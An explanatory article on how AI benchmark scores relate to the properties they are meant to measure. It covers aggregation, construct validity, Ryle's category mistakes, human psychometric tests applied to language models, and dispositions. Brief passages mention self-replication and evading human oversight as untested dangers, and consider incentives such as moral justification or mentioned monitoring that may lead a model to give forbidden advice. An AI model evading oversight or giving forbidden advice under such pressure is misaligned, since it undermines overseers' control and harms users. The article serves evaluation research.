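# Category errors and proxy confusion in AI measurement

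## Metrics, proxies and the properties they stand for

Researchers, companies and regulators judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely by numbers, such as the share of exam questions a system answers correctly or the share of dangerous requests it refuses. A *metric* is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number or a label, and a *score* is the result. People usually use the score to learn about a *target property*, the thing they built the metric to capture, such as skill at reasoning or safety in use. Psychologists call a target property a *construct* when nobody can observe it directly.

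A score usually serves as a *proxy*, a quantity that people use as evidence of a different property, the target. Proxies are legitimate and science needs them, but people can make two mistakes when they infer claims about the world from them. They make a *category error* when they ascribe a property to something that could not have it, or treat one logical kind of thing, such as an event, as another, such as a lasting ability. They fall into *proxy confusion* when they assume that a claim true of the proxy is also true of the target property, without an argument linking the two. Philosophers and psychologists worked out most of the ways of exposing both mistakes long before the development of language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

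### From recorded answers to a claim

Many of the scores in public debate come from benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review of the science, defines a benchmark as a standardised test or metric for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. A benchmark consists of items (the questions or tasks), a scoring rule for marking each response, and an aggregate that combines the marks into one number.

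The choice of aggregate matters more than one might expect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every prompt six times, and another language model judged each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference. The researchers then combined the same judgments in several ways. The simplest aggregate is the average share of correct answers. The strictest scores families of four closely related prompts. If a model got *c* of its six answers to a prompt right, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. The family's score is the product of these chances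 for its four prompts.

Suppose a model gets one of its 24 answers to a family wrong. Its simple accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. On the strict aggregate, three prompts contribute a factor of 1 and the fourth contributes 5/15, so the family scores 33%. In the exam, the five best models reached 96% to 98% on simple accuracy and averaged 85.8% on the strict aggregate, from the same recorded answers. Simple accuracy measures how often a single answer is right, while the strict aggregate measures how often a model gets sixteen answers all right. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "the score" cannot tell which one it is.

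In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol four attempts at each of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that subject experts wrote to be very hard. A grader compared the recorded final answers with the benchmark's answer key, and the score was 47.3%. The *measured quantity*, meaning whatever a score actually depends on, was the share of answers that the grader judged to match the key. The target property was the ability to solve advanced physics problems. Its *bearer*, the thing that has the property, was the model together with the software tools it could use. Such scores invited the claim that leading models still struggle with advanced physics.

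Physicists then reviewed the 98 questions on which every attempt had failed in a separate run. They attributed 86 of the failures to the question or answer key, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Removing the faulty questions raised the score to 78.7%. That figure also needs caution, because the auditors looked for faults only among questions the model had failed. Faulty questions it passed stayed in, and removing only failures raises any average. Still, if only 8 of the 98 failures were real mistakes in physics, the original 47.3% was poor support for the claim.

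### Why a thermometer misleads nobody

Someone who reads a mercury thermometer looks at the length of a column of mercury and reports the temperature of the room. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes an instrument's indication, which is a state of the instrument, from the measurement outcome, which is a knowledge claim about the object being measured. To infer the temperature from the length, a person has to assume that mercury expands with heat in a known way and that the thermometer has had time to settle.

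The proxy is harmless because physicists understand these assumptions. They can check a mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer, which works on a different principle. They also know that mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so the column can't indicate temperatures below that. Philosophers call tying a concept to a measuring procedure "coordination". *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) describes how scientists refined the concept of temperature and the instruments for it together, over many rounds.

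AI benchmarks mostly lack a good account of why their scores should rise and fall with the target property, and of when they stop doing so. Thermometers have a better account of this, although they also measure indirectly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because benchmarks measure abstract constructs indirectly, but the example of thermometers means that indirectness alone cannot be the difference.

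### Three different mistakes

In ordinary measurement error the score itself is wrong. One problem in PHYBench, another physics benchmark, concerns the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P* with a fourth resting on top. GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6). The key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity, but the grading program compared the form of the two expressions and gave zero. Across six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues traced 308 apparent failures to 194 faulty questions or keys, 95 grading errors and only 19 errors by the model. (For two of the benchmarks they had no way to count grading errors.)

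Proxy confusion can occur even when every score is correct. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of a model that does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, from which people conclude that it has doctor-level expertise. The missing premise is that performance on the benchmark justifies a conclusion about the broader capability, which *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) calls the transferability assumption. This premise is fairly safe for human candidates, because nobody reaches the exam without years of other training. A model may have the exam answers and little else that a doctor has. Ansari and colleagues did not treat their own near-perfect corrected scores on problems with a definite final answer as evidence that a model can do physics research. They had also set GPT-based agents to work on several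 open problems in theoretical physics, and by September 2026 had not fully solved any of them.

A false-belief test checks whether the subject can keep track of what someone else wrongly believes. An evaluator who treats a model's correct answer to one such question as the capacity to understand beliefs makes a category error. The answer is an event, while the capacity is a *disposition*, a property defined, like fragility, by what its bearer would do under given conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that passing a single test does not establish a capacity and that failing one does not disprove it. Inferring the capacity from one answer is risky, though more answers could strengthen the inference. Equating the two implies that the model loses the capacity if it then fails the same question in another format.

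Each mistake has a different remedy. Better grading corrects the zero for the rope problem, and a study of how well exam scores predict clinical work could in principle justify the claim about doctors. When the mistake is treating an answer as a capacity, no data can fix it, and the evaluator has to restate the claim before evidence can bear on it.

### Reliability and validity

A metric is *reliable* to the degree that it gives the same score when nothing relevant has changed, for example on a second run or with a different grader. It has *construct validity* to the degree that it captures its target property, though theorists disagree about what counts as capturing it. The PHYBench grader is reliable but lacks construct validity, since it would give the same correct answer a zero every time.

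A measure cannot be valid unless it is reliable, because a score that varies at random cannot track anything steady. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce its score perfectly and still leave out much of the construct it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the capabilities of concern under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% went to the tendency to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as fact) and 31.2% to the reliability of performance. None went to self-replication or evading human oversight, so scores on those questions, however stable, are not evidence about either danger.

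Adding more benchmarks does not by itself remove the difficulty, because averaging their scores cancels only independent faults. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that there are many tests of mathematical reasoning, so one might expect their separate faults to cancel out in an average. But if every test consists of short problems with a single right answer, averaging will not remove that shared fault. *Measurement in Science* raises the same worry about physical instruments with a common bias.

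Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" in a second sense, to mean that a model gets easy things right every time. This is a property of the model, not the metric, so a perfectly reliable metric can show that a model is unreliable.

### Four levels of measurement

Nobody can check whether a metric captures its target property without first saying what that property is. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme for this from political scientists, who have long had to measure contested things such as democracy. It has four levels:

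- The *background concept* is the whole spread of meanings that people attach to a word.
- The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition, including an account of which observable phenomena the concept causes or consists in.
- The *measurement instruments* are the procedures for obtaining numbers, such as test items, instructions to human annotators and scoring rules.
- The *measurements* are the resulting scores.

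Their main example is text that demeans social groups. To systematize this concept, a researcher picks the groups and lists linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The systematized concept is then the number of such patterns in each output of the system. The researcher decides only afterwards whether to count them with trained annotators or a classifier. This order separates objections to the concept, such as that the list omits slurs, from objections to the instrument, such as that the program that adds up the counts has a bug.

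Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. For example, the MATH paper ties mathematical "reasoning" to "problem-solving abilities", while the FrontierMath paper ties it to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Some benchmarks count correct answers, and others count correct or redundant steps. If a model does well on one test and badly on another, nobody can tell whether one of the tests is faulty or the two measure different things under the same name, unless each test has a systematized concept.

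The gap also makes it hard to say what counts as a fault. On some benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, scores correlate with how often particular numbers appeared in the system's training data. This correlation is strong evidence of a fault if reasoning means working an answer out from what the problem states, whatever the numbers are, but it is merely interesting if reasoning means only getting school problems right. Defining reasoning in advance would settle which interpretation applies. It would also let outsiders such as mathematics teachers join the argument, since they can dispute a definition more easily than a scoring script.

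Wallach and colleagues argue that current evaluations can no longer be defended on the grounds that they "kind of work" and everyone uses them, because people are putting AI systems to more and more real uses. That defense has some force for narrow skills, such as finding a way across a two-dimensional map, which hardly need a theory to measure. It is much weaker for concepts like "reasoning" and "harmlessness", because people disagree about what those words mean.

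### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark designers handle these steps. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. One reviewer coded each article with a fixed questionnaire on the phenomenon (the target property), the task, the metric and the claims.

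| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of the target property | 21.8% | all 445 articles |
| A contested definition | 47.8% | articles that give a definition |
| Convenience sampling only | 12.3% | all 445 articles |
| Convenience sampling along with other methods | 27.0% | all 445 articles |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests used to compare results | 16.0% | all 445 articles |
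| Some evidence offered for construct validity | 53.4% | all 445 articles |

On these figures, about 59% of the benchmarks had no definition or a contested one. Convenience sampling means taking items from whatever dataset is easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a school competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a benchmark built from them gives little evidence about arithmetic with larger numbers. Few of the benchmarks used statistical tests, so many differences between models were published without a check on whether chance could explain them.

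The paper is slightly inconsistent on two of the figures. A later passage applies the 47.8% to all benchmarks, and an appendix tally lists 225 contested definitions and 203 agreed ones, which would put the contested share slightly above half. The results section has "another 27.0%" using convenience sampling in part, which makes 39.3% altogether, but the recommendations give 27.0% as the total. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and everything after 2024.

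The reviewers' inconsistency is a bigger worry. Two of them independently coded a random 46 of the articles. They agreed 93% of the time on whether an article belonged in the review, but only 54% of the time on whether it defined its target property. Bean and colleagues correct for chance agreement with the statistic (observed agreement − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*), where *k* is the number of possible answers and 1/*k* is how often raters who pick at random would agree. For a yes-or-no question with 54% agreement, the statistic is 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the sampling method, where reviewers could tick several options, agreement averaged 38%. The shares for missing definitions and for convenience sampling could therefore be well off in either direction.

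## Category mistakes: ascribing a property to the wrong kind of thing

A researcher can define a target property carefully and still ascribe it to something that could not have it. Philosophers, following Gilbert Ryle, call this a "category mistake", which means the same as "category error". They have argued about the idea for most of a century, and some doubt that it explains anything.

### The visitor who could not find the university

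*Descartes' myth* (Ryle, 1949) describes a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge who is shown the colleges, libraries, playing fields, laboratories and offices, and then asks where the university is. He expects another building, but the university is the organization of what he has already seen. He has no false beliefs about any of the buildings, and a longer tour would not correct his mistake.

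Another of Ryle's examples, the Average Taxpayer, is closer to AI metrics. John Doe can be a friend or an enemy of Richard Roe, but not of the Average Taxpayer. If he keeps thinking of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will imagine a ghostly man nobody ever meets. Similarly, the average score of the five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* was a property of the group, and may not have been the score of any one model.

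Ryle's target was René Descartes's picture of the mind as a second thing that exists alongside the body. He thought capable people make category mistakes when they theorize, even though they use the same words correctly every day. One sign of a category mistake is a list that joins things of different types. A shopper who buys a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove has bought a pair of gloves, but the pair isn't a third item. It would be just as odd to report that a model produced 480 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and an ability to reason. If the model has the ability, it shows in how the model produced the answers.

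Ryle (1938) gives a more general test in *Categories*. Two things belong to different categories if there is at least one sentence with a gap that the name of one fills sensibly and the name of the other fills absurdly. For example, "Socrates" sensibly fills the gap in "… is in bed", but "Saturday is in bed" is grammatical and absurd. By this test, an answer and a capability belong to different categories, because an answer can contain a spelling mistake but it is absurd to say that a capability contains one.

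The test has two weaknesses. First, "I" and "the writer of this paper" both refer to Ryle, but only "I" fits the gap in "… never wrote a paper" without absurdity. Taken literally, the test puts one man into two categories, so an absurdity may come from the description rather than the thing described. Second, the test relies on people to recognize absurdity. Ryle ends the paper by asking what the tests of absurdity are, and leaves the question open.

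### Why there is no agreed definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* quotes a dictionary that defines the error as assigning to something a quality that can "properly" belong only to things of another category. The problem is the word "properly". If it means "truly", then "Two is odd" counts as a category mistake, since only odd numbers are odd, but the sentence is simply false. If it means "grammatically", then "the boys eats" counts as one too. Most philosophers therefore work from clear examples, such as "The number two is green", and argue about what is wrong with them. Glock (2014), in *Nothing categorical on categories*, describes how the view that no coherent doctrine of categories is possible became common.

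A sentence can make a category mistake and still be meaningful, contrary to the most popular view. "The thing I am thinking about is green" makes sense when the thing is a pen and seems absurd when it is the number two. Whether the sentence is meaningful does not depend on what the speaker is thinking about, so it must be meaningful in both cases.

Others hold that category mistakes have a meaning but are neither true nor false. Most logicians accept two principles: a claim is true if and only if what it states is the case, and false if and only if what it states is not the case. If "Two is green" is not true, then by the first principle two is not green. If it is not false either, then by the second principle it is not the case that two is not green, which is a contradiction. Defenders of this view therefore have to give up one of the principles.

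A third view is that the sentences are false, and sound odd because nobody would have a reason to assert them. However, "2 + 2 = 5" is just as obviously false and doesn't sound odd in the same way. "The number two isn't green" also sounds odd, even though it would be true on this view.

On the remaining view, these sentences are like "George stopped smoking", which presupposes that George used to smoke. In the same way, "is green" presupposes that its subject has a color. The view explains why the negative sentence is as odd as the positive one, and why "If numbers have colors, then the number two is green" is not very odd. It explains less well how category mistakes differ from other failed presuppositions.

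On all of these views, nobody should assert a category mistake, so evaluators can avoid the error without settling the dispute. The views differ in what a critic has to show. If the sentence is meaningless, analyzing its words is enough. If it is false, the critic must give the same kind of reasons as anyone who denies a claim. The presupposition view is the most useful in practice, because a critic who adopts it has to name the specific thing the speaker took for granted.

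### The bearer test

For AI metrics, this suggests a two-step test. The first step is to identify what the evaluators scored, and the second is to ask whether it could have the target property. If it could not, the claim is a category error. If it could, but the claim is about something other than what was scored, the claim needs an argument linking the two.

A single answer can be correct, long or rude, and it can be dangerous if it contains working instructions for a weapon. It cannot be reliable, in the sense of getting things right every time, because that takes many answers. A grader can mark an answer as false, but whether it was a lie depends on what produced it, so the number of false answers is not necessarily the number of lies.

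The same model gives different answers on different runs, and it can adopt many personas when its instructions change. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have not agreed whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population. The choice affects what the numbers describe. If one researcher runs a single model 100 times and another runs 100 models once each, both get 100 sets of answers, but the spread describes one model in the first case and a group of models in the second.

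Suppose a company sends 100 dangerous requests to its chatbot. A separate filter blocks 60 of them before they reach the model, and the model refuses 38 of the other 40. The product has a refusal rate of 98%. Nobody knows what the model would have done with the 60 blocked requests, so its own rate on the full set could be anywhere from 38% to 98%. A model could have a refusal rate of 98%, so claiming that this one does is not a category error, but the test measured the product. The difference matters if someone obtains the model and runs it without the filter. Tools raise the same problem for capability scores, because a model that gets its sums right with a calculator may not get them right without one.

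An uplift study compares people who attempt a task with a model's help to people who attempt it without. Suppose that 30% of novices succeed with an ordinary search engine and 45% succeed with the model, an uplift of 15 percentage points. Suppose also that 80% of experts succeed with the search engine and 82% succeed with the same model, an uplift of 2 points. Uplift is therefore a property of a comparison between two groups, on one task, with a particular alternative to the model, and not of the model alone. No individual participant has a measured uplift, because each worked only with the model or only without it.

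A large uplift in such studies does not show that the model can do the task by itself, since people did part of the work, and a small uplift does not show that the model is weak, because participants may have ignored good advice or done well without it. Uplift can still be a relational property of the model, as fitting a certain lock is a property of a key. For example, "This model raised novices' success at this task from 30% to 45%, compared with a search engine" is a valid claim about the model.

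### Can a finite benchmark stand for general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, attacked the use of benchmarks as measures of "general" ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. He walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, opens a door labeled "Everything Else", and finds himself outdoors. Their main cases are ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures for testing object recognition, and GLUE, a set of tasks for testing language understanding. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

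1. A benchmark tests a system on a particular dataset, and in practice the dataset defines the task.
2. Every dataset is finite and reflects the place and time of its making. For example, 45% of the images in the 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States.
3. The designers did not choose the contents by a theory of the ability. GLUE's designers collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing.
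4. General ability means competence across an open-ended range of tasks and settings.
5. So success on the benchmark shows competence on the tasks in it, which is not the same as general ability. Adding tasks does not help, just as adding rooms would not complete the museum.

The conclusion is right that the two are different, but a proxy does not have to be the same as its target. A poll of 1,000 voters is not the electorate, yet it supports claims about the electorate because pollsters sample from a known population by a known method. If being finite were enough to rule out general conclusions, it would rule out those from polls and drug trials too. The argument therefore depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. Designers can address step 3 by choosing tasks more systematically. Step 4 is harder to address because nobody has a list of all possible tasks to sample from.

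If general ability is the way a model's particular skills fit together, then looking for a separate test of it is like Ryle's visitor looking for the university among the colleges. But general ability might instead be a single underlying cause of those skills, in which case the comparison would not hold.

The paper belongs to a period when systems usually needed extra training for each task. In January 2021 Microsoft described its DeBERTa model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as an important milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of artificial general intelligence. Their conclusion is about benchmarks, and it still holds now that one model can write software, describe pictures and solve advanced physics problems. Anyone who took the paper as a reason to think that general systems were far off would have been misled.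 The best evidence that today's models are general is the variety of things they do, which no single score captures. As models gain abilities, any fixed set of tasks covers a smaller share of them.

Benchmarks can still support narrower claims, as Raji and colleagues accept. Sühr and colleagues describe work in which researchers built a new version of ImageNet's test set and found that the models' accuracy changed a good deal but their ranking stayed the same. Such rankings are stable only among models that were trained on the same data, so they do not justify comparing models with people.

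### Human tests and measurement invariance

Sühr and colleagues bring a stronger charge against people who treat a model's score on a human test as evidence of a human trait, such as intelligence or extraversion. They call this an "ontological error", meaning a mistake about what sort of thing exists. If someone put a heart rate monitor on a robot arm and it showed 0, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. Their argument has four steps:

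1. Psychologists design a test for a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and check on a sample that people's answers vary with the trait as expected.
2. A score indicates a level of the trait only where that relation between trait and answers holds.
3. Language models do not come from that population, and the relation may not hold for them.
4. So nobody should interpret a model's score as a measurement of the human trait until someone has established the relation for models.

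The check that they propose is for *measurement invariance*, which means that a test works the same way in different populations. In a simple version, a person's answer *X* to one item is

*X* = α + λξ + ε,

where ξ is the person's level of the trait, α is a baseline and ε is noise. The number λ, called the loading, is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. The test is invariant if respondents with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers whatever group they belong to. Bathroom scales are invariant in this sense if two people of equal weight always get the same reading, give or take the same noise. A weaker form of invariance requires only that the loadings match.

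Sühr and colleagues tested an item about being inventive, which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so it accounted for about 6%. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

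This comparison is flawed because the human figure describes differences among 470 people, while the GPT-4 figure describes differences among runs of one model. If GPT-4 had a perfectly stable personality, ξ would be the same on every run, leaving no variation from which to estimate a loading. A low loading is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 lacks a stable trait. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable, and they limit their conclusion to that use of the test.

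Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoided the problem by comparing 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality test. Agreeing with some items indicates more of a trait, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, while agreeing with others, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less. A respondent might also have a bias *b* toward high numbers regardless of the item. If ξ is the respondent's trait level and *m* is the midpoint of the scale, the respondent's average answer is about ξ + *b* on the first kind of item and 2*m* − ξ + *b* on the second. Across respondents, the covariance of these two averages is the variance of *b* minus the variance of ξ, so it is negative if respondents differ mostly in the trait and positive if they differ mostly in bias.

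Across the five traits in the test, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 for people and between +0.61 and +0.81 for models. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. More capable models had less bias, but it did not disappear. This is good evidence that differences in these scores are mostly not differences in personality. It does not show that models have no personality, since the trait would also vary little if the models resembled one another.

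*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for 50 models and 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to values. A single component explained 47.1% of the variation in scores. It seemed to reflect partly how readily a model claims inner experiences and partly how far it gives socially desirable answers. A difference between two models' "empathy" scores could therefore come from either tendency.

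Researchers discovered these serious failures by collecting data, whereas nobody needs data to know that a robot arm has no pulse. Sühr and colleagues say that no one can prove that models lack personality, and that a failure of invariance may mean either that the test is flawed or that the trait works differently in the new group. Invariance can also fail between human cultures, for example when a word has different meanings, and nobody infers that people in one of the cultures have no personality. The evidence establishes proxy confusion between the score and the trait. To show a category error, a critic would have to argue that models could not have the trait at all.

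### The functionalist reply

Functionalists deny that an argument for a category mistake can rest on what a thing is made of. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in linking a system's inputs, its behavior and its other states. On this view a machine could be extraverted, or could reason, if something in it played the right role, even though the machine isn't human.

Functionalism offers a good reply to the claim that a model could not have a trait, but it does not support inferring a trait from a test score. A trait's functional role includes much more than answers to a questionnaire. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) notes that developers can solve the problems in a human intelligence test themselves and write the solution into a program, which then passes without the ability the test is meant to reveal in people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do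 Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behavior in realistic tasks, and in some cases the correlation was negative. A functionalist should take that as evidence that the scores do not measure those traits in models.

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) offers evidence that a functionalist might find more promising. The study gave 14 model variants the answers of 272 Taiwanese students on one psychological scale and asked for predictions of the same students' answers on six others. The larger variants reproduced the correlations found in people but exaggerated them. In the larger instruction-tuned variants, the internal activity also had a structure that matched the human pattern. Something in these models apparently tracks how human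 traits go together. But the bearer test still applies, because the traits belong to the students, and a psychologist can predict an anxious patient's answers without being anxious.

### When the charge assumes what it should prove

People sometimes say that machines cannot reason and that suggesting otherwise is a category error. The argument seems to be that only a certain kind of thing can reason and a machine is not of that kind, so it is absurd to say that a machine reasons. If the kind is "human being" or "living thing", the first premise is what the two sides disagree about, and calling it a category error to say that machines reason only makes that premise look like a point of logic.

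According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arthur Prior complained in 1954 that anyone who thought category mistakes were false rather than meaningless was now considered a heretic. In 1960, Willard Van Orman Quine dismissed the orthodox view that they are meaningless as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". If Prior and Quine were right to doubt this view, "machines can reason" is at worst false, and anyone who denies it has to give reasons.

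A feeling of absurdity is a weak reason to call a sentence a category mistake, because it depends on what people take for granted. "The priest is pregnant" sounds absurd to people who assume that all priests are men, but ordinary to people who know of churches that ordain women. The philosopher Ofra Magidor adds counterexamples to two rules that seem obvious, that only numbers can be prime and that only physical objects can be green. Mathematicians call some polynomials prime, and an afterimage, the patch of color that remains after someone looks at a bright light, can be green. Magidor concludes that "green" requires its subject to have a color, but not to be a physical object.

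Her point gives a way to tell a sound charge from one that begs the question. The critic should state a requirement for the property that both sides accept and that doesn't name the kind of thing in dispute, then show that the bearer fails it because of the kind of thing it is, so that no further testing could change the result. The critic should also be able to restate the claim without losing any facts. As Ryle wrote in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), to explode a myth is to re-allocate the facts and not to deny them.

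Calling a single answer "reliable", in the sense of being right every time, is a clear category mistake, because that property requires many answers. The evaluator can say instead that the model got 23 of 24 such questions right.

Whether "This model reasons" is a category error depends on what reasoning requires. If the critic says it requires being human, the argument is circular, because it assumes that only humans can reason. If it requires drawing conclusions from premises and revising them when the premises change, both sides might agree, but then only experiments can show whether a given model does so. The claim may turn out to be false, but it is not a category error. A critic might also say that reasoning requires consciousness. That is not circular, but many people would reject it. The critic may have good arguments for it and for the further claim that machines could not be conscious,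 but has to make those arguments rather than just call the claim a category error.

Ryle only partly supports this critic. He took it as known that the higher forms of human conduct are unlike the behavior of machines, but he also attacked the idea that intelligence is a hidden extra process behind what people do. A critic who grants that a model draws the right conclusions from its premises and revises them when it should, but still asks where the reasoning is, may be making the same mistake as Ryle's visitor, who saw the colleges and libraries and then asked where the university was.

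## Performance on a test and the capability or tendency behind it

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle treated abilities as dispositions, like the brittleness of glass, rather than as extra items behind what someone does. A glass that breaks at noon was brittle all morning, and a glass that nobody ever drops can be just as brittle.

A performance on a test is an event, so treating it as a capability is a category error in Ryle's sense. It makes sense to say that a performance took forty minutes, but not that a capability did. Even a benchmark score that covers thousands of performances only summarizes what happened on those occasions, while a claim about a capability also covers occasions that never arise.

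Confusing a model's test performance with the capability or tendency behind it does little harm while conditions stay the same as in the test. It matters when someone wants to know what the model would do with longer problems, different instructions or a reason to misbehave.

### Demands and incentives

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, build a theory of AI measurement on this distinction. They describe a disposition with the expression

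p(v | π, θ),

which is the probability of a behavior *v*, given the circumstances π and the system's own properties θ. (The symbol π is only a label here, not the number.) For a glass, *v* is breaking, π is the force of the blow and θ is whatever about the material makes it break. For a model doing arithmetic, *v* might be a correct final answer, and π might include the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying the sum involves. To measure the disposition, an evaluator holds the system fixed, varies π and records how often *v* occurs. The result is a curve. The evaluator can still take a single number from it, such as the largest number of steps at which the model remains accurate.

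Voudouris and colleagues define a capability as a disposition that varies with demands, which make a behavior harder or easier to carry out, and a propensity as one that varies with incentives, which make the system more or less inclined to attempt it. Suppose the behavior is giving forbidden advice. The user might offer a moral justification, seem desperate or mention that someone is monitoring the conversation. These details may change whether the model writes the advice without changing how hard it is to write. Success normally falls as demands rise, whereas an incentive can make the behavior more or less likely. The researchers allow that other features of the circumstances, such as the time available or the ambiguity of the request, may define further kinds of disposition.

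They also require a causal basis, meaning that properties of the system and of the circumstances together cause the behavior. Ryle would have disagreed with part of this, because he thought that calling glass brittle lets us predict how it will behave but does not report a hidden cause. The disagreement makes little difference to an evaluator, because Voudouris and colleagues ask only for evidence that changing the circumstances changes the behavior. An evaluator can find the number of steps at which a model starts to fail without knowing what goes wrong inside it.

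### The tea and the glass

The measurement has four steps:

1. Specify the system, for example the bare model or the product with its filters and tools.
2. Form a hypothesis about which features of the circumstances cause the behavior to change.
3. Turn those features into variables and measure them before testing the system.
4. Vary them systematically, with repeated trials, and estimate how the probability of the behavior responds.

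Voudouris and colleagues explain the first step with a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is just as fragile inside the box, but if someone drops the box and the glass survives, they have tested the glass and the box together. Similarly, testing a chatbot with its filter tests the two together. People use the filtered product, so the researchers do not say that evaluators should always test the model alone. But a hard enough shake can still break a glass in a box, so it helps to know about both the model and the product.

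One argument against ordinary benchmarks compares them to a crude way of measuring the temperature of a cup of tea. Suppose that nobody has a theory of how things expand with heat. Someone dips eight indicators into the tea: five glass tubes of unknown liquid, each with one mark on it, a piece of chocolate, and two people's hands. They record whether each liquid passes its mark, whether the chocolate melts, and whether each person flinches. Five of the eight answers are yes, so they report the tea's temperature as "62.5%". This number tends to rise with heat, but it also depends on the choice of indicators. If someone replaced the three that gave a "no" with more sensitive ones, the same tea would have a temperature of 100%. A score of 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, likewise depends on which problems its designers collected.

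The example works best against someone who thinks that 62.5% is an amount of mathematical ability. It works less well against benchmarks in general, because an average score does contain information about the disposition. If π₁ to πₙ are the circumstances of the *n* items, the expected score is

(1/n) [p(v | π₁, θ) + … + p(v | πₙ, θ)],

which is the average height of the curve at the points the designers happened to choose. Suppose that half the problems take one step and half take ten. A model that solves all the short problems and a quarter of the long ones scores 62.5%, and so does a model that solves 62.5% of each kind. The score predicts equally well how each would do on another test with the same mixture. It is useless for choosing which of them to trust with a ten-step problem. Voudouris and colleagues accept that such averages are useful for narrow engineering purposes, so the fault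 lies in what people infer from them.

### When difficulty means whatever models get wrong

Psychologists have a well-established way to separate how good the test-takers are from how hard the questions were. *Item response theory* gives each test-taker *j* an ability θⱼ and each item *i* a difficulty bᵢ. In its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

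p = exp(θⱼ − bᵢ) / (1 + exp(θⱼ − bᵢ)).

Here θ is a single number and doesn't capture everything that matters about the system. The chance of success is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is greater by 1, and 88% if it is greater by 2. Nobody observes ability or difficulty, so a statistician estimates them together from a table of who got which items right.

Voudouris and colleagues object that the two terms are circular when the estimates come from that table alone. An item gets a high difficulty estimate because many models failed it, and a model gets a low ability estimate because it failed items that others solved. An evaluator who explains a model's failure by the item's difficulty is therefore saying only that models tend to fail that item. The evaluator also can't tell from the numbers how to write a new item of a given difficulty, and two items with the same difficulty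 may be hard for unrelated reasons. The estimates change when the evaluator adds stronger or weaker models to the comparison, although one model's capability cannot depend on which others took the test.

Defenders can answer a good deal of this. Estimating two unknowns from the same data is not a fallacy if the result makes predictions that could fail. The Rasch model implies that items come in the same order of difficulty for every system, and it gives probabilities for answers that the statistician has held back. It also limits how much the choice of other models can matter. According to the formula, the logarithm of a system's odds of success, p/(1 − p), is θⱼ − bᵢ. For two systems on the same item, the difference is

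(θ₁ − bᵢ) − (θ₂ − bᵢ) = θ₁ − θ₂,

so the difficulty cancels out. Adding a third system may move the zero point of the scale, but it should not change the gap between the first two by more than statistical noise. If it does, the Rasch model does not fit the data, and the statistician can find that out.

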